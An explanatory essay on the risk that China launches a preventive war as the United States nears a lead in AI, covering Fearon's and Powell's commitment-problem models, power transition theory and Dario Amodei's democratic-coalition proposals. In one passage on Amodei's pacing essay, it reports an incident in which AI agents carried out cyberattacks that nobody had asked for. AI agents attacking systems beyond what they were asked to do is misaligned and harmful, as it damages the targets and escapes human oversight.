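# Preventive war risk when an autocracy faces a democracy's growing AI lead

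## Preventive war, the AI lead and the democratic peace

A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders see a rival growing stronger and expect that fighting now would go better than fighting or negotiating later. The rival need not have attacked or be planning to attack. The idea dates back at least to Thucydides, who traced the Peloponnesian War of 431 BC to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

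In the last few years, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea of preventive war to the United States and China. Several American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. If the United States built either well ahead of China, it might quickly gain a very large military and economic advantage. China's leaders could foresee this and might prefer to fight, or to sabotage the American effort, while they still could. The United States might also be tempted to use force to keep its advantage.

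### Prevention and preemption

The usual modern example of preventive thinking is Germany in 1914. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, that Germany could still win for now, and that the government should therefore provoke a war soon. Historians still argue over how much this reasoning drove Germany's decisions in July.

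"Preventive attack" is a broader term than "preventive war" and includes sabotage, cyberattacks and limited strikes meant to stop a rival from gaining power, whether or not a war follows. For example, in June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad, because Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on an American data centre to delay the training of a new AI system would also be a preventive attack.

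A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Whether Egypt would have attacked is still disputed, but whether the strike was preemptive depends on what Israel believed. A preventive attack differs mostly in timing, because the attacker fears a threat over the next decade rather than the next week. Politicians blur the two because preemption sounds more like self-defence. The American government defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, though by the definitions used here it was a preventive war.

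### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer, and the puzzle is why states ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave this puzzle its standard form in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, the stronger state can expect 50 from a war (60 minus the 10 lost) and the weaker can expect 30. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. A range like this exists whatever the odds of victory, because war destroys value that the two states could have divided between them.

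One of the two standard answers is private information. Each government knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and each has a reason to exaggerate them in order to get a better deal. Since both know this, neither can simply take the other's word, and a state may reject a fair offer because it thinks the other side is bluffing. (Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thought them a lesser cause, since states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere.)

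The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. In the territory example, a new technology might, in five years, cut the weaker state's chance of winning from four in ten to one in ten. A war would then bring it nothing on average, so the stronger state could demand nearly everything. The stronger state may promise today to leave its neighbour a share of 35 for good, but no court can enforce the promise, and the neighbour knows the stronger state will have little reason to keep it once the balance has moved. The neighbour must therefore choose between a war now, worth 30, and a decent share for five years followed by next to nothing. It may well choose the war, even though neither side has hidden anything from the other.

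A power shift is an expected change of this kind in each side's chance of winning, and so in its bargaining strength. Formal models cover how large and how fast the shift must be before war becomes the better choice. Private information and commitment problems need different remedies. Inspections and frank talks can ease a dispute caused by private information, but they do little about a commitment problem, and they could make things worse if the weaker side learns that it had underestimated its rival's progress.

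### The democratic peace

Democracies have almost never fought wars against each other. Political scientists call this pattern, and the theories that explain it, the democratic peace. The philosopher Immanuel Kant anticipated part of it in 1795, and Michael Doyle brought it into modern debate in 1983. The finding applies only to pairs of democracies. Democracies have fought many wars against other kinds of state, as the United States did in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and the claim that they are more peaceful in general is much more doubtful. The United States is a democracy and China is not, so the finding by itself gives no reason to expect peace between them. Some of the explanations for it might still apply if they hold up to testing, such as the idea that elected leaders answer to the people who bear the burdens of war.

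### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The best-known case for a democratic lead in AI is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Amodei described what powerful AI might do for the world if things went well, but he was less hopeful about peace than about medicine. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would by itself favour peace or democracy, since both sides of a conflict can use it, and he noted that better surveillance and propaganda help autocrats. He therefore thought it very important that democracies have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

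Under Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting clear advantage, even if only temporary, to build military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for countries that support the coalition, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more of the world joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting "a superior foe". The democracies might then make their advantage last. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal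 democracy seemed to have won for good.

In terms of the bargaining puzzle, this deal would be offered at the end of a power shift. By then China might do better to accept it than to fight a vastly stronger coalition, but China does not have to wait that long, and Amodei's discussion of peace in the essay does not cover what an isolated adversary might do in the meantime. The terms are also harsher than they look. He hoped that democracies would use their superior AI to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, and that this would gradually tilt the world towards democracy. Many Chinese citizens might welcome that, but to the Communist Party it would look like a plan to end its rule, and a government that expects to lose everything under a peace has less reason to keep it. If every state did become a democracy, the democratic peace would cover every pair of states. Until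 then, the dangerous relationships are all between a democracy and an autocracy.

Much of what Amodei said in 2025 was about chips. After the Chinese company DeepSeek produced models close to the American frontier, he told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that it had joined the three to five American companies able to build such models, and that whether it stayed among them would depend on how many chips it could get. Anthropic, responding to that year's AI summit in Paris, wanted the next summit to treat the need for democracies to keep the lead as a central subject. Amodei also answered the complaint that state regulation would hand China the lead, writing that the real risk was filling Chinese data centres with American chips.

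Amodei put more emphasis on the military side in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that at some level the only way to answer autocratic threats is to outclass them militarily, and that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. He also gave two reasons why falling behind would be dangerous. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader may pull away and become very hard to catch. And nuclear weapons might not protect the state that fell behind, because powerful AI might find its submarines, attack its early-warning satellites or manipulate the people who operate its weapons. He was not sure that any of this is feasible, but he thought the stakes were too high to assume that it isn't. Amodei meant these as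 reasons to fear a Chinese lead, but they also give China reason to fear an American one.

In May, Anthropic argued in a policy paper that elected governments, not authoritarian regimes, should be responsible for the most advanced AI. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the coalition's members share chips freely and deny them to adversaries, defend one another against hostile AI, and reject AI-powered repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Otherwise, the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed repressive. Each member would run its own affairs, but the ban on repression would require China to give up AI surveillance that the state already uses. Amodei also described how large the power shift could be, comparing a country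 whose rival is three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for in an incident at OpenAI. The last of its three proposed steps is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to whether their compliance can be verified. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei would have the democracies slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, since a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

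Taken literally, that rule would let the democracies use up their whole lead on safety, leaving no power shift for China to fear. But Amodei also presents pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead he would give up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, covers principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses five, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

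Some people who share Amodei's worries about AI reject the coalition outright. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a closed group of states is the wrong body to govern risks such as a biological weapon designed with AI or an AI system out of control, because these would not stop at the coalition's borders.

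### Two temptations

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but he asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He suggests that Beijing could see its chance to act disappearing. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort itself before the advantage became durable. Would an autocracy be tempted to strike as a democracy neared a lead in AI?

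The most extreme fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against all others and to keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI could deliver one, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to a bearable level, which is technically very demanding. But they think the fear of such an advantage could be enough to prompt a preventive strike. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake might accept even a risk of nuclear war. It would first have to believe that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it to destroy its rival. Doubt about any of these weakens the case for striking, and the writers whom Patell and Guest cite differ enormously on how likely a preventive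 conflict is.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains the same split between fact and belief. Fearon argues there that AGI will not free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear retaliation, so even a far richer and better-armed power could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could still lead a state to attack.

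The other question is whether holding the lead tempts the democracy to lock it in, by force or by other means. Denying chips to China, which is already American policy, is a mild form of this, while bombing Chinese data centres would be a severe one. If the lead is only temporary, as Amodei allowed in 2024, then the leading side also has limited time to act, and an attack to stop China from catching up would be preventive in the same sense as a Chinese attack to stop the United States from pulling away. Each side's temptation also strengthens the other's, because a China that expects the United States to lock in its lead has more reason to act early. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether elections, legislatures and a free press would hold a leading democracy back, and on whether anyone in Beijing would stake the country's survival on those restraints.

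## How a shift in power can make war rational

A rival's growing strength makes war worth considering only if the shift in power is large enough to outweigh the expected losses from fighting. The size of the shift required depends on the government's patience and on what it could get by negotiating instead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) combines these factors in a very simple model of two governments. Both are rational, know everything about each other and act as single decision-makers, so only the commitment problem can cause a war between them.

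### Fearon's model

State A is rising and state B is declining. In the case of AI, A would be the United States and B would be China. B declines only in the sense that its chance of winning a war falls, though its economy and army may keep growing.

The two states dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 in every period (a year, for example), forever. In each period, A demands a share x of the benefit, and B either accepts the remaining 1 − x or goes to war at a cost c to itself. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. Both states value future benefits somewhat less than present ones, by an amount set by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. When δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90% of the same benefit today, and one two periods away is worth 81%. The entire stream of benefits is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

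A would win a war in the first period with probability p₁. In the second period that probability rises to p₂ and stays there, and both states know this from the start.

It is easiest to begin with the second period. By fighting then, B could expect (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. A has no reason to leave B more than that, so it raises its demand until B is only just willing to accept. In the second period and every later one, A therefore demands

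x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ).

The first part reflects A's better odds. The second part is what A can extract because B would rather not pay for a war.

Back in the first period, A can see that B is tempted to fight and can try to buy it off. The most that A can hand over is the whole benefit of that period, so the best B can hope for by waiting is

1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ),

while fighting at once is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. Putting A's later demand in place of x₂, multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and cancelling shows that B does better to fight whenever

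δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The left side is the shift in power, with A's future strength discounted slightly because it lies in the future. The right side is the cost of war multiplied by a number that is tiny when B is patient (0.01 at δ = 0.9). The cost of war matters so little because B does not escape it by waiting. Once A is stronger, it will use B's reluctance to fight to extract almost the same amount from B in negotiations.

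The condition holds only while p₂ + c(1 − δ) is below 1, because A cannot demand more than the whole benefit. Beyond that point, A takes everything, and B must choose between war now and one good period followed by nothing.

### A worked example

Let δ be 0.9 and let each side have an even chance of winning today, so p₁ is 0.5. War would cost B 0.5, which is half of one period's benefit and 5% of the value of the whole stake. B is then indifferent between fighting now and waiting when p₂ is about 0.56. If A's chance of winning will rise by more than about six percentage points, B prefers to fight now.

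Now suppose that p₂ is 0.9. Fighting at once gives B half of 10, less the cost, which comes to 4.5. Waiting gives it 1 in the first period and then 0.05 in each later one, for a total of 1.45. B would in fact fight at any cost below 4. (Without the limit on A's demands, the formula would have B accept a cost of up to 31, three times what the entire stake is worth.)

Suppose A offered B the whole benefit of the first period and about 39% of the benefit in every later one. B would get 4.5, the same as it expects from war, and A would get 5.5, more than it could expect from a war that did it no harm. A slightly more generous offer would leave both strictly better off than war. But when the second period comes, A can hold B down to 5% instead of 39%. B knows this beforehand, so it rejects the offer. A then has to fight a war that it would have made concessions to avoid, and it would have gained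 from a way to commit itself to the offer.

B can prefer war even when it would probably lose. If A already had a 70% chance of winning today, fighting would still be worth 2.5 to B, compared with 1.45 for waiting. B would prefer war as long as its chance of victory was above about one in five. Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 on something like this reasoning. A China that is already behind in AI, and expects that it would probably lose a war, could therefore still find an early war the better choice. The United States could reason the same way if it expected its lead to fade.

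The result is very sensitive to how much B cares about the future. If δ were 0.6, the whole stake would be worth only 2.5 and fighting would bring B 0.75, so B would do better to take everything on offer in the first period and accept the later loss. The result also depends on how long B's weakness would last. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) begins with a two-period version of the game. With even odds today and δ at 0.9, B would never fight there, even if A were certain to win any war in the second period, because one period of having everything makes up for one period of having nothing. On this reckoning, an American lead in AI that Beijing expected to last a few years would be much less dangerous than the permanent lead implied by fears of a decisive strategic advantage.

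### Fear of the peace

In this scenario, A does not plan to attack B. After the first period, A gets what it wants by demanding it, and B gives way because fighting would leave it worse off. In Fearon's words, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

His modern example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to dictate terms to countries that depended on it, even though it would not have invaded the United States. The American-led war was meant to keep Iraq from gaining that power. Saddam Hussein's intentions hardly mattered, since fewer competing sellers of oil would have meant higher prices.

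The same applies to an AI lead. Chinese leaders could be quite sure that no American army would ever land in China and still fear the terms they would have to accept on Taiwan, trade, or the uncensored channels of information that Amodei hoped democracies would open. Fearon's more recent argument that AGI will not free any state from nuclear retaliation is therefore only partly reassuring. It rules out an invasion, but the preventive motive would disappear only if nuclear weapons also limited what the stronger side could demand in peacetime. They may well do so, since a state that can threaten devastation is hard to coerce. But B can't commit to carrying out that threat, because when the time comes it will prefer a bad peace to a war. Fearon notes that if B could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, A would gain nothing from the shift and B would have no need to fight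 now.

In Fearon's model, B distrusts A because of the position A will be in once power has shifted, not because B doubts A's motives. The two states know each other's motives perfectly and know that both would like to avoid a war. Many accounts of how rivals drift into war instead rest on doubts about motives, with each side unsure whether the other is greedy or merely frightened.

In Fearon's account of 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, which could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but nobody would have believed the promise. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into one. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself. At the start of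 the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and fear of Russian growth mainly made them more willing to risk war. This kind of risk-taking is probably the likelier danger with AI as well. Chinese leaders might never decide on a preventive war, yet take risks in a crisis over Taiwan that they would have refused if they had thought time favored them.

### Powell's general condition

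In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), the political scientist Robert Powell compares Fearon's result, which comes from one particular game, with models of civil wars, party politics and coups. In a model of coups by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs, and a rich elite finds it worthwhile to overthrow it only during an economic crisis. The majority would willingly promise low taxes to prevent a coup, but once the crisis has passed, the elite can no longer threaten one and the majority will want to raise taxes again. The elite foresees this, so it stages a coup during the crisis. In each of these models, a temporarily weak side needs to make concessions to a temporarily strong one to avoid conflict. It can't make all the concessions at once, and it will later be strong enough to stop making them.

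To put this generally, let V be the value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. Let a₁ be what A could secure by fighting now, a₂ what it could secure by fighting in the next period, and b₁ what B could secure by fighting now. A can give B this period's benefit, which is 1. Beyond that A can credibly promise only what will remain after it has taken what it could then get by force. B therefore fights if

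b₁ > 1 + δ(V − a₂),

and rearranging this gives

δa₂ − a₁ > V − (a₁ + b₁).

The left side is the growth in what A can get by force, and the right side is the total the two states save by not fighting. War follows when one period's shift in power is larger than that total.

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), reduces this to a very simple form for the case of preventive war. If war destroys a share d of the prize and A's chance of winning rises by Δ, and if both states are very patient, B fights when

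Δ(1 − d) > d.

A shift therefore has to exceed d/(1 − d), which grows quickly as war becomes more destructive:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning needed for war |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| One third | more than 50 points |
| 50% | more than 100 points, which is impossible |

If the two sides start with even odds, A's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 points, so no shift is large enough to make war rational once war would destroy a third of the prize. The shift must be bigger if the states are less patient. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, even odds and a fifth of the prize at risk, the threshold rises from 25 points to about 33.

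These numbers look far more peaceful than Fearon's because the two models differ in who makes the offers. Suppose war would destroy half the prize, A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 90%, and δ is 0.9. If A makes the offers, as in Fearon's game, it leaves B with 5% of the benefit in later periods. Waiting is then worth 1.45 to B and fighting is worth 2.5, so B fights. In Powell's version, B makes the offers. A would expect 45% of the prize's value from war, so it accepts 45% and B keeps the other 55%. Waiting is now worth 5.95 to B, so it has no reason to fight.

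Powell's condition is therefore the more demanding test, since it is met only when no way of bargaining could prevent war. Even if it isn't met, peace depends on how the two sides divide what they save by not fighting, and a government that has just pulled far ahead in AI seems unlikely to leave most of that to its rival. Chinese leaders imagining life under an American lead would probably picture something closer to Fearon's version.

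A full nuclear war would destroy far more than a third of almost anything that two countries could dispute, but a smaller attack might destroy much less. Both models also assume that war settles the dispute permanently, whereas sabotage that delayed an American AI project by a year would give B only a year before the same shift in power resumed.

### Other ways to the same problem

Powell's condition also covers preemptive attack. If striking first improves a state's odds, each day it spends negotiating gives the other side a chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. For patient states, the arithmetic is the same as in the table, except that the relevant shift is the gap between A's chance of winning if it attacks and its chance if B attacks. An AI system that made surprise attacks more effective would add the risk of preemptive war to that of preventive war. Fearon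 doubts that the advantage of striking first is ever large enough to cause a war on its own. He argues that even in 1914 European leaders did not think in those terms, and he finds it more plausible that such an advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would keep.

A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that two states could avoid war over such concessions as long as each one changed the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize,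 the shift has to be fairly large, at least d/(1 − d) again, to make war certain. Governments can license AI chips a few thousand at a time, which makes them easier to bargain over than a trained frontier model, which could shift the balance sharply if handed over.

Powell's 2006 article also drops the assumption that each state acts as a single decision-maker. A governing faction that has to share the country's resources with a rival may prefer war to a settlement that would make the country as a whole better off, if winning would improve its chances of staying in office. This is more likely when the state expects to win, when the war would destroy little and when a faction out of power gets very little. The model isn't specific to autocracies, but that last condition may fit them especially well, since an autocrat who loses office often loses more than a defeated president does.

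Powell describes one other route to war, which involves no shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state might prefer one expensive war to paying forever. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely could "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but he was troubled by having to maintain it.

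This explanation differs from the more familiar one, in which states fight because they misjudge each other. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on the familiar explanation, and he points to Britain in the 1930s. As Britain learned more about Hitler, it grew steadily surer that it could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." If the problem had been ignorance of what Hitler wanted, learning more about him should have made a settlement easier.

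### Shifts that come slowly

In 2004 Powell doubted that economic growth, the usual reason one country overtakes another, changes the balance of power fast enough to cause war in the way his own theory describes. If a country grows several per cent a year faster than its rival, the balance eventually changes a great deal but barely moves in any single year. He added that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. Much of the worry about AI is that it could shift the balance by a large amount within a year or two.

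Slow shifts in power can also lead to war if they last long enough, as Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). Powell's set-up can illustrate why. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that δ is 0.98, and that A's chance of winning rises by five points a year for eight years, from 50% to 90%. Each year's rise is far below the threshold of 25 points. But even if A gave B the entire benefit for those eight years, and afterwards took only what it could get by fighting, B would receive about 19.4 in total, less than the 20 it could expect from going to war at the start. A therefore can't credibly promise B enough to keep the peace through all eight years, although war need not come in the first year.

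This weakens the reassuring argument that AI's military effects will take many years to arrive because armies are slow to adopt new technology. A patient government cares about how far the balance of power will eventually move. But a slow shift is harder to predict with confidence. The states in the model know exactly what the odds will be in eight years, while a real government would have to weigh the chance that the leading state falters or that its own engineers catch up. A slow shift also leaves more time to negotiate.

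In these models, power shifts regardless of what anyone decides. But governments and companies choose to undertake AI projects and can try to conceal them. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have modelled power shifts that result from this kind of choice, where one side may try to hide what it is doing.

### Bargaining over power itself

If everyone can see the shift coming, A could also offer to limit how much stronger it becomes. Fearon noted briefly in 1995 that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and that European powers that took territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often let their rivals make matching gains.

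Chadefaux proved this idea in a model where two states divide a territory, which they value for itself, and a stock of military resources, which matters only because it determines who would win a war. When the states can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state hands over or gives up enough of its military resources now that it could not profit from breaking its promise later, which makes the promise believable. A shift in power therefore explains a war only if something also stopped the two states from bargaining over the shift.

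States have often struck bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken the Royal Navy, but it gave up much of that programme under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by a treaty of 1951, went further and placed two industries essential to war under a common authority. The authority couldn't physically force France or Germany to comply, but it could give early warning if either began to cheat, without holding back German economic growth.

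It is unclear how much these cases prove, since Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without any treaty. Chadefaux replies that successful bargains are mostly invisible, because states often forgo a build-up that they expect to provoke a war. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the absence of a crisis can always be counted in its favour.

Chadefaux's list of reasons why such bargaining fails is more useful, and several of them apply to AI. Knowledge, experience and morale are hard to hand over. AI is partly an exception, because anyone can copy a trained model's file, though not the skill of the people who built it. A more serious difficulty is that wealth and military power often come from the same source. Chadefaux remarks that China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The United States would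 face the same choice with AI, since the systems that might alarm Beijing are largely the ones that American companies hope to sell.

A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-player model, this can cause a war that the first two states could have avoided on their own. Domestic politics may also obstruct a bargain. In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty that many in the army and on the political right regarded as treason. A leader who survives making such a bargain still can't guarantee that a successor will honour it.

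Chadefaux also argues that, where the same assets provide both wealth and power, war is more likely if the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because the rising state then refuses to make the large early concessions that would keep the peace. He suggests that autocrats can usually plan further ahead than elected leaders. If so, the most dangerous pairing is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, which is the pairing in the American and Chinese case. He acknowledges that the support for this is weak, since nobody can observe a government's discount rate and the effect would be hard to separate from others, including the democratic peace. The premise is also questionable, because an autocrat who worries about a coup next year may have a shorter horizon than a democratic party that expects to govern again. The argument is too weak to rely on heavily, but it does show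 that a shift in power is not necessarily safer when the rising state is a democracy.

### Evidence for the mechanism

The best direct evidence that Powell could cite in 2004 came from party politics. Rui de Figueiredo had argued that a party in office that expects to lose power soon will restrict what its successors can do, even if that makes government work worse. He found that in American states, fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when they were politically weak. This supports the general logic, but locking in a budget rule is very different from starting a war. Power in a two-party legislature also changes hands overnight, and Powell conceded that it was less clear how power could shift so fast elsewhere.

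In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek used laboratory games to separate the commitment problem created by a sudden shift in power from the effects of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was shifting, it made no significant difference whether the players also had private information.

The players were students, so the result is limited evidence about governments. It does suggest that people don't need training in game theory to see why they should strike before they grow weaker, and that they will act on it. But an experimenter can set the odds of winning and tell both players, while Chinese and American leaders would have to guess them, and their advisers would probably disagree. A student who chooses to fight also risks a small payment at most, so the students' choices are a poor guide to how anyone would behave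 when cities could be destroyed.

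## Power transition theory and the record of states falling behind

Power transition theory holds that great-power war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. A. F. K. Organski set it out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, long before anyone modelled shifts in power as a bargaining problem. He was partly disputing the old idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace. He thought peace was more likely when one state was far stronger than the rest. The others would not dare attack it, and it would have little reason to attack them because existing arrangements already suited it.

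### Parity, overtaking and dissatisfaction

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid. The dominant state at the top has shaped the rules on trade, territory and alliances to its own advantage, while the great powers just below it have less influence and benefit less. States move up mainly by industrialising, which they do at different times and which outsiders can't easily prevent. A large country that industrialises late, as Germany did after Britain, can therefore close the gap in a few decades. If it is satisfied with the rules, it can overtake the dominant state without a war, as the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. If it thinks the rules are unfair to it, it will have a motive to fight and, at parity, a fair chance of winning.

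Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. They then divided the years since the mid-nineteenth century into periods of roughly 20 years and checked which pairs of leading contenders had fought a major war:

| Balance between the two contenders | Periods with war | Periods without war |
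|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 0 | 6 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Every war coincided with an overtaking, but half of the overtakings happened without war. The sample of 20 cases is very small, and even that number overstates the evidence. Organski and Kugler had only four wars to work with (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), so at least one must appear more than once among the five cases of war. The test also changed the theory. In 1958 Organski had expected the challenger to attack shortly before it caught up, but the 1980 data suggested that war came after it had pulled ahead.

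An attack by the rising state is puzzling because, in Fearon's model, that state gains by waiting and the declining state is the one that wants war. Defenders of power transition theory can reply that a dissatisfied challenger may be impatient, or that the dominant state may refuse to give up privileges in step with its decline. Both replies are reasonable, but they can't be tested with the counts in *The War Ledger*.

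A more basic dispute is over why states go to war. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* uses a data set of wars from 1648 to the present and finds that rising, great and dominant powers have seldom fought mainly for security or material gain, and far more often for standing, meaning rank and respect among other states. Lebow concludes that the record offers no support for power transition theory or for rationalist theories of war such as Fearon's. Coding a war's main motive requires judgement, though, because leaders usually have several motives and tend to describe them all in terms of honour.

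### When the dominant state pulls away

An American lead in AI would reverse the situation Organski had in mind. The United States is already the dominant state, and if it built AGI well ahead of China, it would pull away from its challenger instead of being caught.

In a passage that P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* reproduces, Organski and Kugler wrote that when one nation gains significantly in power, the others may take fright and try to reverse the gain by war, or the nation that gained may try to make its advantage permanent at its opponent's expense. An AI lead would create nearly the same two temptations for Beijing and Washington. But their theory as a whole implies that the danger falls as the gap widens. China's economy is about two thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates, but larger after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, so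 whether the two countries are at parity today by the theory's 80% standard depends on the measure. If AI made the American economy several times larger, they would clearly not be at parity, and China would have little hope of winning a war even if it were more dissatisfied than ever.

Power transition theory is the most reassuring of the theories because it predicts less danger once the leader is far ahead. But a preventive war would come before that, while the two sides are still close and the weaker one can see that it will fall behind. Greater strength may also make the leader more likely to fight. *Gravitating toward War*, a statistical study of conflict between states, confirms that unequal pairs look less prone to conflict when one compares only the ratio of their power. But large and powerful states also get into more conflicts, because they have more reasons to fight and can do so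 further from home. AI would make the United States stronger and leave China roughly as it was, so the wider gap would lower the risk of conflict while the growth in American power would raise it.

Unlike Organski, Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* that the states most likely to start major wars are dominant military powers that expect to decline. Their leaders consider how strong they are now, how far they will fall if they do nothing drastic, and how likely that fall is. A hard line might halt the decline but could also set off a war that nobody intended, while doing nothing risks a later attack by the rising state. Copeland assumes that leaders choose whatever gives their state the best chance of survival. His central example is Germany in 1914, which had the strongest army in Europe.

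The difficulty for AI is that the United States would be dominant and rising, while China would be declining from second place. Copeland holds that where there are several great powers, a declining state needs marked military superiority before it will risk a major war, because it may have to fight all of them. With only two great powers, it has one opponent to beat, so it might attack even if it is only equal or somewhat weaker. Which case applies depends on how much Japan, India and the European states would matter in a war between the United States and China. China could also be the stronger side in the waters around Taiwan while falling behind globally, and there it would be more like Germany in Copeland's account.

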